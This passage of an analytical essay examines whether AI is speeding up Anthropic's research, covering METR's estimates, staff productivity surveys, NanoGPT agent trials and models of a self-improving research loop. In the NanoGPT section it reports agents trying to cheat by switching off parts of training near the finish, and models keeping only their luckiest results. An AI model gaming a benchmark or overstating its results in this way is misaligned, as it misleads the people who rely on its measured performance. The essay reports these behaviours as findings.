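Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a real drawback of publishing them, but withholding them leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement at the points where they would most want to test it.

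The finding on bottlenecks is the hardest to rely on. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. The evidence would bear directly on the dispute over whether researchers can replace computing power if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic removed the analysis. METR also says it is not confident in the conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

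METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and a private version of it. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In August, Anthropic had described its internal Model 2 as only somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the gap was 1.5 points on the AECI, or about six weeks of progress at the old rate.

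In an earlier disagreement of this kind, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's November findings describe such a case.

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to quantify. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace.

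### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in progress. It is more confident that Anthropic's training computation did not cause the acceleration, because the computation kept growing but its growth did not speed up.

Even with computing power ruled out, a company can progress faster because it hires more people, finds better data or discovers a new training method. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

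The causes of faster AI progress are hard to separate. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability but not on the fourth, with models trained to reason at length improving two to three times as fast as other models. In the same few months as the acceleration, companies also made much more use of reinforcement learning and gave their models more computing power when answering questions. Faster progress can therefore come from a change in method, whether people or AI systems devised it.

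METR's figures allow a rough calculation of AI's contribution. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. With the same 80% share, the multiplier is about 1.2 if the pace has risen to 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 if it has tripled. This calculation assumes that the 80% figure is accurate and that AI contributed nothing to the old pace.

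Most of the contribution comes from models that assist people. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous work matters less so far, though METR sees signs that it will soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. The speed-up is therefore evidence for the research loop, but people still do part of the work in it.

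### Why reported productivity misleads

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In interviews and informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company as much.

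Even if the answers were accurate, they would be compatible with METR's estimate. Suppose staff work 12 times as fast on 55% of the research and AI doesn't speed up the rest. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole goes twice as fast. With a sixfold gain on the same 55%, it would go 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the reported productivity from sixfold to twelvefold therefore raises the company's overall pace by only 9%.

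The answers are probably inaccurate, though. In a survey, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed (how much less time their tasks take) and value (how much more useful work they produce). Suppose an AI system draws ten charts for you that would have taken a day by hand. You might report that it saved you a day, although you would never have spent a day on them. Estimates of speed can also be too low if AI lets people take on more valuable tasks than before.

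METR had similar complaints about the staff survey in the February risk report. It said that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that earlier research had shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The survey in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview had 18 respondents, four of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. One changed answer would have moved that share by more than five percentage points.

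The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the loop comes from the same system card. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, calls a true fourfold gain very unlikely and guesses 1.55 instead. It also estimates that a true fourfold gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. METR's figures for October imply a multiplier of 1.7 on AI progress, close to what Redwood expected from a fourfold gain. Either staff have become much more productive since April, METR gives AI too much of the credit, or productivity gains speed up progress more than Redwood assumed.

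Anthropic counts the code its contributors merge, a measure that does not rely on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled how much each researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree.

In a simple model, research depends equally on code and on everything else, and output rises with the square root of each. Eight times as much code then produces 2.8 times as much research. If the new code is twice as wordy as the old, the real increase is fourfold and research only doubles. If code accounts for a quarter of the research instead of half, the eightfold increase produces 1.7 times as much research.

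This also assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code. A commenter on Kwa's post describes being able to test more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before, in which case the extra code doesn't lead to more discoveries.

Anthropic has also used its own models to rate how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. It put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In a post quoted by thezvi, Benjamin Todd projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the data cover a very short period. The first tasks handed to Claude are also likely to be the easiest, and handing over a quarter of the research doesn't necessarily make that quarter go faster.

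The pace of progress is harder to estimate from OpenAI's figures. The hundredfold increase in the research computing power it uses to run coding models shows that its researchers rely on them far more, but not how much they gain from them. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028.

A controlled trial would avoid most of these problems. When METR ran one in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. For the follow-up, METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably measure the time developers spent on a task while running several agents at once (METR, 2026). METR believes developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence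 of how much faster.

### What agents achieve alone

Agents that work without people are easier to measure because nobody has to estimate how long the work would have taken people without AI. METR's NanoGPT trial, which also bears on diminishing returns, used a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 steps.

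METR (2026) compared agents with people by cost, looking for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than the agent. Two of the most active volunteers suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, which METR priced at roughly $2,500. An AI model's estimate of the effort behind past improvements was about the same. METR then started six agent runs from record number 78, set in March 2026, and let each spend up to about $10,000.

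GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR retested the final versions of their work, because the models had only kept their luckiest results. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At METR's price for human work, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%. No agent's expenditure horizon was above $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest.

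The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to use. He called one low-level change by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one" but considered most of the others little more than adjustments to settings. The agents tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

The trial has some weaknesses that could make agents look worse than they are. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better set-up would have needed fewer of them, though it doubts that such a set-up would have raised the largest gain. METR (2026) also counted four recent contest records credited to AI agents by April, so some of the improvements that agents are good at finding may already have been made. METR's estimate of the price of human work relies mostly on two people's recollections.

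Newer models do much better. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes giving two agents two weeks on a version of the contest where the aim is to use fewer training steps. After about 10,000 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. In a later Prime Intellect test, models started from 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% of that gap and Claude Opus 5 54%, while Claude Fable 5 closed 82% in just under nine days.

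These are one company's own tests, and matching an existing human record is easier than beating it, especially if the methods behind it were in the model's training data. Still, METR's trial is out of date as a measure of what the best agents can do. A model that reaches four-fifths of the human gain in nine days could save a company a lot of research time, even if people still have to find the remaining fifth.

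NanoGPT also suits agents well because every run ends with a number. Agents do less well when success is harder to define. METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Even when a change works, they may not want to maintain it.

Research judgement is harder to score than code, and the experiment Salvaggio cites suggests that agents are weaker at it than at engineering. METR limits its estimate of a doubled pace to well-specified tasks and is less sure about broader ones. So the strongest measurements are for the work where AI is most likely to be helping, and we may learn little from them about the choice of research direction.

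### Whether the loop could sustain itself

The futurist and novelist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that there is no sign of runaway improvement. He published this in September, before METR's findings, which are evidence against the view that there is no acceleration at all, but much weaker evidence against his claim about the strength of the loop.

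In Jones's model of research, with staff and computing power growing steadily, AI can be added as a feedback loop of strength k, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If k stays below 1, progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − k) times the pace it would have had without the loop. The same formula gives the factor by which a nuclear reactor below its threshold multiplies the neutrons supplied to it.

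| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps speeding up |

A loop at half the threshold strength of 1 is therefore enough to double the pace. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate a gain of 9% per point, when 15% is needed to reach the threshold, which gives a strength of 0.6. METR's doubling fits that estimate reasonably well, and a doubling alone is no reason to conclude that the loop has passed the threshold.

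Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, which would eventually raise the pace by 11% to 25%. This is hard to reconcile with a lasting multiplier of 1.7, but it could be consistent with a temporary one. When a company gives all its researchers a much better tool, the pace jumps, and in Jones's model it then falls back as the remaining improvements get harder to find. A year of data may be too little to distinguish such a burst from a lasting change.

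The doubling doesn't rule out a loop above the threshold either, since the pace in such a loop would also pass through twice its old level. The yearly average doesn't show how the pace changed during the year. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its old level in October 2025 and stayed there, the next year will bring another 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate. A pace that started at the old level and grew by about 10% a month would have the same average, but it would now be 3.2 times the old pace. If that growth continued, the next year would bring about six years' worth of progress.

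METR has observed that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which supports the view that the pace is growing, but it has not published the figures. Even a pace that kept growing would not establish self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's training computation was growing too. Separating the effect of the self-improvement loop from such outside inputs would require the company's quarterly gains, along with its staff numbers and its computing power for training and experiments.
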